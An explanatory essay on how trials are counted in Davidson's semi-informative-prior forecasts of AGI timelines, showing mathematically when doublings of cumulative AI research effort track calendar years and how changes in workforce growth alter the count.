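# When doublings of cumulative AI research effort track calendar time

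## Counting AI research effort in years and in doublings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Nobody knows how much research it takes to build it, and some forecasters use no theory of how researchers will do so. They treat past research as a series of failed attempts, estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and combine the chances over future attempts. One attempt might be a calendar year, or it might be a fixed proportional increase, such as a doubling, in cumulative research effort. These two units can give very different counts of attempts for the same period.

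Suppose 100 people work in one research field and 10,000 in another for a year. If we count by years, each field has made one attempt. If we count labour in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher, the small field has added 100 and the large one 10,000. To count proportional increases, we also need to know how much work each field had done before the year began. The table assumes 1,000 researcher-years for the small field and 20,000 for the large one.

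| | Field of 100 people | Field of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Total researcher-years before | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total researcher-years after | 1,100 | 30,000 |
| Calendar years added | 1 | 1 |
| Researcher-years added | 100 | 10,000 |
| Doublings of the total | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The proportional count depends on a field's past effort as well as its headcount. If the large field had already accumulated a million researcher-years, its 10,000 people would add only 1% to the total in a year, or 0.014 doublings, about a tenth of what the small field adds.

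The workforce, r, is the number of people doing AI research in a given year. Cumulative effort, R, is the total number of AI researcher-years up to a given date. A doubling is an increase of R to twice its earlier value. If R grows from R1 to R2 between two dates, there are log2(R2/R1) doublings, which need not be a whole number. A trial is the unit of time or effort that a forecast treats as one attempt with a constant, unknown chance of producing AGI.

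### Davidson's framework

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made a forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that most histories take as the start of AI research. This person hears once a year how much time, labour and computation the field has used, and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asked what chance they should give to AGI by some later date. He deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, so the answer is only a starting point that a forecaster would then adjust using that evidence.

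The mathematics comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed a constant, unknown chance of sunrise each day, treated every possible value of that chance as equally likely at the outset, and arrived at a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After the 64 years of AI research without AGI up to 2020, the same rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year. But it also gives AI research a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within its first ten, which is too high because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

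Davidson kept the assumption of a constant, unknown chance and made the rest adjustable through four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success a forecaster gives the first trial before seeing any failures. The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower that chance. The name comes from treating the initial belief as if it were based on imaginary earlier observations, some of them successes. The start date, usually 1956, determines which failures count. The fourth input is the definition of a trial.

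If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v).

In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work, a forecaster who starts at 1/100 with one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/110. Davidson considers that too small a drop, because 100 failures in a row have only about a 37% chance of happening if each trial has a 1/100 chance of success. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate would fall to 1/1,100, which he considers too large a drop. He settles on between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

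He defines a trial in three ways: as a calendar year, a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, or a 1% increase in the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used for the largest training run to date. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years roughly doubles his central probability of AGI by 2036. That comparison involves only time and labour, so it is simpler than a comparison with compute, which depends on chip prices and budgets as well as on researchers.

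### Ignorance of the order of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, gives one reason to measure labour in percentages rather than in researcher-years, the more obvious unit. He describes a problem by its difficulty D, meaning that people solve it once they have spent D resources on it. We can estimate D fairly well for a plan to give every child a laptop, but he argued that for an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine, we do not know D even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that we would not put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X, for any X.

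A belief that passes the test spreads over several powers of ten, and with little reason to favour one of them over its neighbours it will be roughly flat on a logarithmic scale. Suppose it is exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time the total reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x),

and every doubling of z adds the same amount, log 2 / log(y/x). If x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is a billion, that amount is 0.301/6, or about 5%. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years carries the same 5% as the step from one million to two million, although the later step takes a thousand times the labour. The value of a single extra researcher-year shrinks in proportion to 1/z.

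These probabilities apply before work begins. After z researcher-years without success, the forecaster rules out the range below z and spreads the probability over the rest. At one million researcher-years, three powers of ten remain, so the next doubling has a 0.301/3, or 10%, chance of success. In Davidson's framework, failure instead lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. The difference comes from the upper limit y, since someone sure that a billion researcher-years will suffice has reason to grow more confident as the total approaches a billion, while Davidson's distributions have long tails and no such limit. The argument from ignorance therefore supports the doubling as a unit but does not settle how a forecaster should respond to failed doublings.

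Cotton-Barratt presents the flat line as an approximation, and it fails where the difficulty has a lower or upper limit. A project that includes 1,000 units of routine work cannot succeed before that work is done. If a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that point. In the discussion under the essay, he added that the argument also depends on the problem being solvable.

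The lower bound is a reasonable concern for AGI, since nobody could have built it in the first year or two. Davidson examined a related case in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, with calendar years as trials. He set both models to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years. The sequential model gave much lower chances early on, but after about 50 years the two agreed to within a factor of two. They agree because neither includes information about how many steps are left.

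Davidson also tried treating each researcher-year as a trial. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success while the workforce grows exponentially, almost all the probability of AGI falls within one or two powers of ten of effort, and within a window of about 20 years. A forecaster who is deeply unsure how hard AGI is should not be that sure of the date. Oddly, even after 1,000 years of failure by an ever-growing workforce, the chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever. As a compromise, he tried making the number of trials in a year depend on the logarithm of that year's workforce. He thought the resulting curves looked plausible but found less theory to support them.

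### A model of research and technology

The economics of research leads to the same unit by another route. Davidson starts from a model that he takes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ r A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, r is the workforce and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes current researchers more productive and negative if it makes them less productive, perhaps because their predecessors have already found the easy ideas.

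The argument requires φ to be below 1. At φ = 1, the growth rate of A, (dA/dt)/A, would equal δr, so technology's percentage growth rate would rise as the workforce grew. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. Davidson points to the same pattern in twentieth-century research, where the number of researchers rose exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

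With φ below 1, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Divide both sides by A^φ, which gives A^(−φ) dA/dt = δ r.
2. Integrate both sides over all time up to the present. The integral of the workforce is cumulative effort, so the right side becomes δR. The left side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1−φ).
3. Solve for A. The result is A = [(1−φ)δR]^(1/(1−φ)), or A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1−φ) and k = [(1−φ)δ]^m.

If φ = 0.5, then m = 2, and 1% more cumulative effort raises technology by 2.01% (1.01² = 1.0201). If φ = −1, then m = 0.5, and the same 1% raises A by about 0.5%. These increases are the same whether R is ten thousand or ten million researcher-years, although 1% of the larger total is more labour. If φ were exactly 1, the integration would give ln A = δR plus a constant, so each researcher-year would raise technology by a fixed percentage, and plain researcher-years would be the natural unit. Davidson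 knows of no empirical support for that exact value.

So far the model does not include AGI. To link technology to the chance of success, Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. He grants that this is a substantial claim, since one could just as well assign equal chances to equal absolute rises in A. He prefers percentages partly because successive 1% rises seem to him to involve similar amounts of qualitative progress, and partly because his uncertainty about how far A must rise spans several orders of magnitude. The second reason is Cotton-Barratt's argument applied to technology instead of effort, so the economic argument is less independent of the argument from ignorance than it first appears. It shows that if our uncertainty about the required technology is spread over a logarithmic scale, so is our uncertainty about the required effort.

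Two simplifications in the derivation become important when growth is uneven. The first is that Davidson assumes a small stock of work from before 1956, sized so that R and r grow at the same rate from the start. Without it, R would have started at zero, and the first researcher-year would have been an infinite proportional increase.

In the model, each additional researcher also contributes as much as the last, although people who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. A common correction is to replace r with r^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Davidson omits this because he argues it would slow AI and other fields alike, which is reasonable for the constant growth rates he uses. When the growth rate varies, however, the integral of r^λ no longer depends on R alone, so doublings of R measure progress only approximately.

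### The size of the unit

Defining a trial as a 1% increase or as a doubling makes almost no difference to the forecast, as long as the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. One doubling equals ln 2 / ln 1.01 = 69.7, or about 70, successive 1% increases. With one virtual success, the chance that the first n trials all fail is β/(β + n), where β = N − 1. If we divide every trial into 70 smaller ones, β and n both grow by a factor of 70, so the fraction stays the same.

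A forecaster who gives the first doubling a 5% chance has β = 19, and the chance of AGI within five doublings is 1 − 19/24, or 21%. If each trial is a 1% increase instead of a doubling, β is about 1,324 and five doublings are about 348 trials, so the chance is 1 − 1,324/1,672, again 21%. Davidson used 0.01% increases in his own calculations. He reports that finer divisions leave his probabilities the same to two significant figures, as long as there are more than five trials in the past and more than five in the forecast period.

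Switching from years to months doesn't change the ratio between the numbers of trials in any two periods. For example, 1956 to 1988 and 1988 to 2020 contain equally many trials in either unit. Switching from years to doublings of R changes the quantity being measured, and it preserves that ratio only if R doubled as often in the earlier period as in the later one. This would have happened if the workforce had always grown at the same exponential rate.

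## Why steady exponential growth makes the two counts agree

Let r0 be the workforce at a reference date, t = 0, and suppose that the workforce has grown at a continuous rate g for all past time, so that r(t) = r0·e^(gt). Cumulative effort is the integral of the workforce over the whole past, from s = −∞ to s = t:

R(t) = ∫ r0·e^(gs) ds = r0·e^(gt)/g = r(t)/g

The total is finite, even though the past is infinitely long, because the workforce shrinks towards zero as we go back.

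Cumulative effort R is therefore the workforce r multiplied by a constant, 1/g. If r grows at rate g, so does R, and the cumulative growth rate h = r/R equals g at every date. R doubles when e^(gT) = 2, so a doubling takes T = ln 2/g years, and a period of D years contains gD/ln 2 doublings. That number depends only on the period's length, so two periods of equal length contain equally many doublings, whenever they begin.

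The starting workforce r0 has no effect on the number of doublings. In the earlier comparison of two fields, the large one had 10,000 people and 20,000 past researcher-years, and the small one had 100 people and 1,000 past researcher-years. If both fields had been growing steadily, the large one's growth rate would have been g = 10,000/20,000 = 0.5, or 65% a year, and the small one's would have been g = 100/1,000 = 0.1, or about 11% a year. On that reading, the large field gained more doublings because it was growing faster, not because it was larger.

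Steady growth also removes the complication of duplicated work, which is accounted for by replacing r with r^λ. If r grows at rate g, then r^λ grows at rate λg, and its integral is r^λ/(λg). Since r is proportional to R, this integral is proportional to R^λ, so every doubling of R multiplies it by 2^λ. Doublings of R therefore remain an exact measure of progress as long as g is constant.

### The converse

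Exponential growth is also the only kind that works. Suppose doublings arrive at a constant rate of c a year, so that R(t) = R0·2^(ct), where R0 is cumulative effort at t = 0. The workforce is the speed at which R rises, so we can find it by differentiating:

r = dR/dt = (c·ln 2)·R

The workforce is a fixed multiple of R, so it grows exponentially at the same rate, g = c·ln 2.

The two counts don't agree when a field adds a fixed number of people each year. If r = at, where a is the number of people added per year, then R = at²/2, and R doubles each time t rises by a factor of √2. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the one before, even though the workforce keeps growing. From year 10, the next doublings come at about years 14, 20 and 28.

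The converse holds only if the rate of doublings is constant at every moment, which is stricter than R doubling every ten years. A field with a ten-year funding cycle could expand and contract within each cycle and still double R every decade, if each cycle repeated the last with twice as many people. Years and doublings would then agree over whole cycles but not within them.

### Doubling times at 4.3% and 11%

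Davidson uses two growth rates in his central forecast. He takes the first, 4.3% a year, as typical of research fields; it is the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by an average of 11.4% a year over the two decades before 2019. These rates illustrate how the formulas work, whether or not AI research really grew steadily.

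At 11% annual growth, g = ln 1.11 = 0.1044, so R doubles every 0.693/0.1044 = 6.6 years. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 contain 64/6.64 = 9.6 doublings. At 4.3%, g = ln 1.043 = 0.0421, the doubling time is 0.693/0.0421 = 16.5 years, and the same period contains 3.9 doublings. MDWiki's *Doubling time* describes the usual shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which gives 6.4 and 16.3 years.

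| | Growth of 4.3% a year | Growth of 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort, in years of work by the current workforce (1/g) | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| Years per doubling | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Doublings per year | 0.061 | 0.151 |
| Doublings, 1956–1988 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Doublings, 1988–2020 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Increase in R, 1956–2020 | 15-fold | 800-fold |

Within a single field in steady growth, the number of doublings is proportional to the number of years. Both columns show this, since in each the 32 years before 1988 contain as many doublings as the 32 years after. The constant of proportionality is g/ln 2, so the number of doublings in a year depends on the growth rate g. A year contains two and a half times as many doublings at 11% as at 4.3%.

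The agreement carries over to probabilities. A forecaster with one virtual success who gives the first calendar year a 1/300 chance has β = 299. The chance of 64 failed years is then 299/363, or 82%, from the earlier formula β/(β + n). For a field growing at 11%, we convert to doublings by dividing β and n by the doubling time of 6.64 years, which gives β = 45.0 and n = 9.6. For a field growing at 4.3%, β is 18.2 and n is 3.9. The chance is still 82% in both cases.

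But the chance of success in the first doubling is 1/46.0, or 2.2%, in the field growing at 11% and 1/19.2, or 5.2%, in the field growing at 4.3%. If the forecaster gave both fields the same chance per doubling, the faster-growing one would have a higher chance per year. In an example from Davidson, a field that grows twice as fast as expected has twice as many trials each year, so its chance of success in the first N years equals the calendar count's chance for the first 2N years.

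### As much effort as in all earlier history

When R doubles, the new work equals all the work that came before it. US President Jimmy Carter said something similar about oil in a 1977 speech. According to the transcript at Today in Science History, he said that the world used twice as much oil in the 1950s as in the 1940s, twice as much in the 1960s as in the 1950s, and more in each of those decades than in all previous history combined. MDWiki explains the remark by noting that oil consumption grew roughly exponentially between 1950 and 1970, with a doubling time of under ten years.

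If consumption had always doubled exactly once a decade, each decade's consumption would have equalled the total for all earlier decades, because those decades would have used 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its amount, and these fractions add up to 1. Carter's "more" could come from faster growth or from a definite start to oil use. For example, if a world with no earlier oil use consumes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in its first four decades, the fourth decade's 8 exceeds the earlier total of 7.

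If AI research had grown steadily at 11% a year, half of all researcher-years up to 2020 would have come after about the middle of 2013. At 4.3%, the halfway point would be in 2003. The table shows how much labour individual doublings take if the field had 10 researchers in 1956, a figure Davidson uses for rough estimates, and has grown at 11% a year since.

| Doubling | Period | Workforce, start to end | Researcher-years added |
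|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1956–1962 | 10 to 20 | 96 |
| Fifth | 1982–1989 | 160 to 320 | 1,530 |
| Ninth | 2009–2015 | 2,560 to 5,120 | 24,500 |

The ninth doubling takes 256 times as much work as the first, but the workforce is also 256 times as large, so both take 6.6 years. A forecast that treats doublings as trials therefore counts the 96 researcher-years of the first doubling and the 24,500 of the ninth as equal evidence that AGI is hard. A forecast in calendar years does the same, although this is less obvious from how it is worded.

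### The long run and the starting stock

Davidson writes in a footnote that if r grows at a constant exponential rate, R grows at the same rate "in the long run". He explains that R takes time to respond when the growth rate of r changes. That qualifier is also necessary for a field with a beginning, because the proof relied on an infinite past.

Suppose a field starts with r0 researchers and no earlier work, and the workforce then grows at rate g. The integral now runs from 0 to t instead of from −∞:

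R(t) = (r0/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

Dividing the workforce by this total gives the cumulative growth rate:

h = r/R = g / (1 − e^(−gt))

At the start h is infinite, and it then falls towards g.

| Years since the start | h if the workforce grows 4.3% a year | h if the workforce grows 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102% | 105% |
| 5 | 22% | 26% |
| 10 | 12% | 16% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 10.9% |
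| 64 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Steady growth (h = g) | 4.2% | 10.4% |

In the first few years, h is close to 1/t whatever the growth rate, because the workforce has hardly changed and each year adds about as much as the last. The proportional gap between h and g is 1/(e^(gt) − 1), where e^(gt) is the size of the workforce as a multiple of its original size. The gap therefore depends on how much the field has grown, not on its age. It falls to 10% once the workforce is 11 times its original size, which takes 23 years at 11% growth and 57 years at 4.3%.

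When a field starts from nothing, its early years can add several doublings to the count. Between the end of its first year and the end of its 64th, a field growing at 11% a year has 12.8 doublings, compared with 9.5 in steady growth. A field growing at 4.3% has 8.3 instead of 3.8. Most of the excess comes before year 20. From then to year 64, the faster field has only 0.2 more doublings than in steady growth, and the slower one has 0.7 more.

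Davidson avoids the problem by assuming a stock of work from before 1956. For r and R to grow at the same rate from the start, this stock must be r/g. With 10 researchers in 1956, it is 10/0.1044 = 96 researcher-years at 11% growth and 10/0.0421 = 238 at 4.3%. Slower growth requires a larger stock because the workforce must have been near its 1956 size for longer.

He justifies the assumption by saying that AI technology was in a steady state of growth, which economists commonly assume. The two assumptions are equivalent in his model. Since A = kR^m, the growth rate of A is m times h. If technology grows at a constant rate, h is constant, and by the converse r must grow exponentially at rate h.

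The assumption is hard to take literally as history. Extrapolating back from 10 people in 1956 gives a single AI researcher in 1934 at 11% growth, or in 1901 at 4.3%. The stock could represent useful earlier work in neighbouring fields such as logic and computing, but nobody measured that work to get 96 or 238. If the true stock was smaller, AI research went through more doublings in its first decades than the steady-growth formula gives. A forecaster would then count more early failures, but later doublings would come at nearly the same pace.

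Economists who estimate the returns to research face a similar problem, because their spending records begin long after the spending did. They usually set the initial stock of knowledge by dividing the first year's research spending by δ + g, according to a survey by Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009). Here δ is a depreciation rate, the share of old knowledge that loses its value each year, not the constant from the economic model above. With no depreciation, the formula becomes R = r/g. Economists estimate g from later spending or from output growth, or assume a figure such as 3% or 5%. For example, *Centrality in Production Networks and International Technology Diffusion* (2023) uses a depreciation rate of 15% and each industry's average spending growth over all the years on record.

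The practice is standard but safer for those economists than for a forecaster who counts researcher-years. At 15% depreciation, a guess of 3% growth makes the initial stock 1/0.18 = 5.6 years' worth of spending, and a guess of 5% makes it 5.0. Without depreciation, the same guesses give 33 and 20 years' worth. Depreciation also shrinks any error in the initial stock by 15% a year, whereas an error in cumulative effort stays the same size and matters less only as new work accumulates. Even with depreciation, the starting point can affect results. Hall and colleagues report that two studies found a somewhat stronger link between research and output within firms when they built their stocks from longer spending records.

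### Three units based on researchers

Trials can also be counted by labour in units other than doublings of R. Davidson compares three units under exponential growth: one researcher-year, a 1% rise in the annual workforce, and a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years (R). Only a 1% rise in R gives the same number of trials every year.

If a trial is one researcher-year, the number of trials in a year is r, which grows exponentially. If a trial is a 1% increase in the annual workforce, we count the steps from a single researcher up to that year's headcount, and start again from one researcher the next year. A year then contains ln r / ln 1.01 trials. Since ln r = ln r0 + gt, this number rises by g/ln 1.01 every year. If a trial is a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, we count only the steps by which R has grown during the year, because the total carries over from one year to the next.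 This gives a constant g/ln 1.01 trials each year.

The next table applies these formulas to a field with 10 researchers in 1956 and growth of 11% a year.

| One trial | Trials per year, 1956 | Trials per year, 1988 | Trials per year, 2020 | 2020 compared with the average earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 10 | 282 | 7,960 | 6.7 times |
| A 1% rise in the annual workforce | 231 | 567 | 903 | 1.6 times |
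| A 1% rise in R | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Equal |

The rows should be compared by how they change over time, not by their absolute numbers, because a forecaster would choose a different first-trial probability for each unit. Counted in researcher-years, 2020 equals almost seven average earlier years of trying. With the annual workforce, the ratio is 1.6, and it approaches 2 as the field grows very large compared with its original size.

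The units differ in how they account for diminishing returns, meaning how much less an extra researcher contributes when others have already done more. Counting researcher-years allows for no diminishing returns. Counting rises in the annual workforce gives each additional researcher in the same year less weight but ignores past work, so the first researcher in year 100 counts as much as the first in year 1. With cumulative effort, all earlier work, whether done this year or decades ago, lowers the value of another researcher-year.

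Davidson rejects researcher-years because they produce overconfident dates, but they do not always give higher chances of AGI. If a forecaster fixes the probability of AGI over the first 100 years and adjusts the first-trial probability to match, counting researcher-years gives very low chances early in the century and high chances only near its end. After that, the yearly chance stays high, while under the other two units it slowly declines. He notes that forecasters could restore a gradual decline by dividing their belief among several units, including researcher-years.

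In the economic model, using researcher-years can be justified by assuming either that φ = 1 or that equal absolute rises in technology have equal chances of producing AGI. The second justification works in fewer cases than Davidson suggests. Technology is proportional to R^m, so equal amounts of research produce equal absolute rises only if m = 1, which means φ = 0. Even then, each successive 1% rise in technology would be more likely than the last to produce AGI, which Davidson doubts.

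His case against using the annual workforce as the unit is weaker, since he objects only that it has no simple basis in the economic model. The unit would also break the link with the calendar, because later years would contain more trials than earlier ones even under steady growth. This doesn't count against it, since years of research may not all deserve equal weight.

Davidson's preferred unit, a 1% rise in R, also has limitations. Like the other two units, it leaves out the evidence that a growing workforce provides, since people may be joining AI research because earlier work went well. It also leaves out any benefit of spreading work over time, which lets researchers build on one another's results, so a doubling counts the same whether it takes one year or sixteen. With steady growth at a known rate, this second omission does not affect the relative weight of any two doublings, because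 they all take equally long.

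## What a change in the growth rate does to the count of doublings

When workforce growth changes, the workforce r and cumulative effort R both start from the values they already had, so their ratio h does not change at once. To find how it moves afterwards, we differentiate h = r/R:

dh/dt = (dr/dt)/R − r·(dR/dt)/R²

The workforce grows at rate g, so dr/dt = g·r. Cumulative effort rises by the work done, so dR/dt = r. Substituting both gives

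dh/dt = h(g − h)

The growth rate of cumulative research effort moves towards the workforce growth rate, g. It rises while it is below g, falls while it is above g, and stays constant once the two are equal.

The delay is easier to see in the inverse, 1/h = R/r, which is the number of years the current workforce would need to repeat all past work. Its equation is

d(1/h)/dt = 1 − g·(1/h)

Each year of research adds one year to 1/h, the time the current workforce would need to repeat all past research. Hiring reduces 1/h, because a larger workforce could repeat that research faster. The two effects balance when 1/h equals 1/g. If 1/h starts at a different value, its distance from 1/g shrinks in proportion to e^(−gt), so 37% of the distance is left after 1/g years and 5% after 3/g years.

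In this delay, g is the new growth rate, so slowdowns take longer to show up than speed-ups. When growth rises from 5% to 20% a year, 1/g is 5.5 years. When it falls back from 20% to 5%, 1/g is 20.5 years.

To count doublings over T years, we add up the new work, which is r0·(e^(gT) − 1)/g, and compare it with the starting total R0. Since r0/R0 is the cumulative growth rate at the start, h0, the number of doublings is

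log2(R(T)/R0) = log2(1 + h0·(e^(gT) − 1)/g)

If the workforce stays constant, the new work is r0·T and the count becomes log2(1 + h0·T). Both formulas for the count depend on the field's history only through h0. Two fields with different histories will therefore have the same number of doublings from now on if their totals are the same multiple of their current workforces and those workforces grow at the same rate.

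### Four changes of pace

The table applies the formula to four fields that had grown steadily until the change, so h0 equals the old g. The last two columns show the number of doublings under steady growth, gT/ln 2, at the old and new growth rates.

| Workforce growth | Years counted | h, start to end | Doublings | Count at the old rate | Count at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up: 11%, then 16% | 16 | 10.4% to 14.3% | 2.97 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
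| Surge: 5%, then 20% | 14 | 4.9% to 15.0% | 2.06 | 0.99 | 3.68 |
| Freeze: 10%, then none | 10 | 9.5% to 4.9% | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Decline: 10%, then −5% | 10 | 9.5% to 3.3% | 0.80 | 1.38 | −0.74 |

In every row the true count lies between the two steady-growth counts. The steady-growth formula can fail badly when a forecaster uses only the latest growth rate. For the decline, it gives a negative count, which is impossible because R can never fall.

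The speed-up comes from a footnote in which Davidson compares a field that grows at 16% a year from 1956 to 2036 with one that grows at 11% until 2020 and at 16% from then on. Both workforces grow at 16% between 2020 and 2036, but the field that grew more slowly before 2020 has fewer doublings in that period, which he calls somewhat counter-intuitive. An example in which both fields have 1,000 researchers in 2020 shows why.

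| | 16% throughout | 11% until 2020, then 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years up to 2020 | 6,740 | 9,580 |
| Researcher-years added, 2020–2036 | 65,700 | 65,700 |
| Total in 2036 | 72,400 | 75,300 |
| Increase in the total | 10.7-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Doublings | 3.43 | 2.97 |

The two fields do the same amount of work after 2020. The field that grew more slowly had already done more work, because it had been closer to its present size for longer. The same addition is therefore a smaller multiple of its earlier total.

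The shortfall has a limit because, in the long run, new work far exceeds both starting totals and the two fields end up with almost the same R. One field's starting total was g2/g1 = 0.148/0.104 = 1.42 times the other's, where g1 and g2 are the old and new growth rates, so it needs log2(1.42) = 0.51 fewer doublings to reach that R. About half of this shortfall arises in the first five years and almost nine tenths within sixteen.

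Slower growth also means the field went through fewer doublings before 2020, 9.6 instead of 13.7. With fewer past doublings that failed to produce AGI, the estimated chance of AGI per doubling rises, but there are also fewer doublings to come by 2036, which lowers the chance of AGI by then. Davidson finds that either effect can be larger.

### Doublings that come after the change is over

The gap between the true and naive counts of doublings is larger for the surge. Growth of 20% a year for 14 years multiplies the workforce by 12.8, but cumulative effort rises only 4.2-fold, because the field starts with as much accumulated work as its original workforce would do in 20.5 years.

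Suppose growth then returns to 5%. From then on, the workforce is 6.5 times as large as it would have been without the surge. Cumulative effort eventually reaches the same multiple, which adds log2(6.5) = 2.70 doublings. Of these, 1.07 occur during the surge (2.06 minus the 0.99 that 5% growth would have given), and the other 1.62, or 60%, occur after it ends.

The cumulative growth rate, h, peaks at 15.0% on the last day of the surge and then takes decades to return to 4.9%. The first ten years of the surge contain 1.26 doublings, and the first ten years after it contain 1.55, even though the workforce is then growing only a quarter as fast. Judging the field's activity by how often R doubles would therefore make it look busiest after hiring had slowed.

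Physics in the United States grew even more sharply after the Second World War. Kaiser (2012) reports in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the annual number of physics PhDs doubled every 13 years on average between 1890 and 1941, and every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The annual number therefore doubled about 3.5 times in those six years. Assuming the running total of physics PhDs was still growing at its pre-war pace in 1945, the formula gives 1.25 doublings of the total over the same six years. Kaiser also notes that by the mid-1950s, universities needed two years to award as many physics PhDs as the country had awarded from 1861 to 1929.

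PhD counts measure training, and graduates go on working for decades. The number of working physicists is therefore a kind of accumulated total, so it responds late to a boom in degrees, and cumulative researcher-years respond even later.

A freeze in the workforce has the same delayed effect in the opposite direction. After steady growth of 10% a year, a field has done as much work as its current workforce would do in 10.5 years. If the workforce then stays constant for ten years, it adds another 10 years' worth, and R grows by a factor of 1.95. Even though the workforce didn't grow, this is 0.97 doublings, less than a third below the 1.38 that continued growth would have produced.

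If 10% growth resumes from the frozen level, the workforce will always be ten years behind its old path. Cumulative effort will eventually be ten years behind too, a loss of 1.38 doublings. Of these, 0.41 are lost during the freeze and the other 0.97, or 70%, after hiring has recovered.

| Ten-year period | Workforce growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 10% | 1.38 |
| The freeze | None | 0.97 |
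| First decade after | 10% | 0.86 |
| Second decade after | 10% | 1.11 |
| Third decade after | 10% | 1.26 |

The first decade after the freeze has the fewest doublings. The growth rate of cumulative effort falls throughout the freeze, so it begins its recovery from its lowest point, 4.9%, on the day the freeze ends.

This result depends on how the field recovers. If employers hired enough people to bring the workforce straight back to its old path, R would still lack the work that researchers would have done during the freeze. That missing work is a fixed amount, so its share of R would fall as R grew, and the loss of doublings would shrink towards zero.

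### When growth never returns

If the workforce stops growing permanently, each year adds the same number of researcher-years to the cumulative total. The first doubling after the freeze takes R0/r years, which is 10.5 years for the field that had been growing at 10%. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, 21 years and then 42, because the same number of people must match a total twice as large. The count of doublings since the freeze, log2(1 + h0·T), still rises without limit, but after a century it is 3.4, compared with 13.8 if the field had kept its old pace.

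In a historical example from mathematics, Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, counted all papers on the theory of determinants and matrices, using Thomas Muir's history of the subject for the earlier period. The total doubled every 11.8 years from one paper in 1760 until about 1880. It then grew roughly linearly, at about the yearly rate it had reached by 1880. Assuming that a field's yearly output is proportional to the number of people in it, Price interpreted the linear growth as a constant number of workers. He suggested that the research front had moved on and recruitment had stopped.

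A doubling time of 11.8 years means that in 1880 the total equalled 17 years of output at the 1880 rate. If output had stayed constant after that, the next three doublings would have taken 17, 34 and 68 years. The total would have doubled 2.4 times from 1880 to 1950, compared with 5.9 times if it had kept doubling every 11.8 years.

The break would also have been hard to notice at first. The constant-output total is 4% below the exponential one after five years, 12% after ten and 33% after twenty. Price could place the change at about 1880 because he had decades of later data. He conceded that the bibliography might have become less complete, but thought this was an unlikely explanation for a change that lasted so long. He also had no data for 1920 to 1930.

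Doublings can become rarer even in a field that is still expanding. *Global Trends in Application of Stereology as a Quantitative Tool* covers biomedical papers that use stereology, a way of estimating three-dimensional quantities from flat sections. The yearly growth rate of the cumulative number of papers fell from 0.69 in 1967 to 0.03 in 2016, and the doubling time rose from 1 year to 20.6 years. The early rate was high mostly because the count started near zero, when a second paper is enough to double the total. If yearly output had grown exponentially at a steady rate, the growth rate of the cumulative count would have fallen and then levelled off. Instead, output averaged 115 papers a year, reached 303 in 2012, and, judging by the final doubling time, had fallen to about 190 in 2016.

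If the workforce shrinks, the number of future doublings is finite. For a workforce that declines at a continuous rate d, all the work still to come adds up to r0/d, so the doublings left are

log2(1 + h0/d)

After 10% growth, h0 is 0.0953. A workforce that shrinks by 5% a year has d = −ln 0.95 = 0.0513, which leaves log2(2.86) = 1.5 doublings, no matter how long the field lasts. The first takes 15 years, and the remaining half doubling is spread over all later time. If the workforce shrinks at the same continuous rate at which it grew, exactly one doubling is left. If it shrinks faster than that, R never doubles again.

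If a forecast gives each doubling a constant chance of success, the probability of eventual success still approaches 100% under a permanently constant workforce, though extremely slowly. If the workforce declines permanently, cumulative effort doubles only once or twice more, and the probability never exceeds the chance of success within those doublings. A forecast that gives each calendar year a constant chance has no such ceiling, because years pass whether or not anyone is doing research.

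Permanent decline is an extreme assumption. Kaiser reports that annual physics PhDs in the United States fell by 47% between their 1971 peak and 1980, or nearly 7% a year, but he treats the fall as part of a repeating pattern of booms and busts. The formula for a decline is most useful as an upper limit on how much a field can add to its cumulative research effort while it shrinks.

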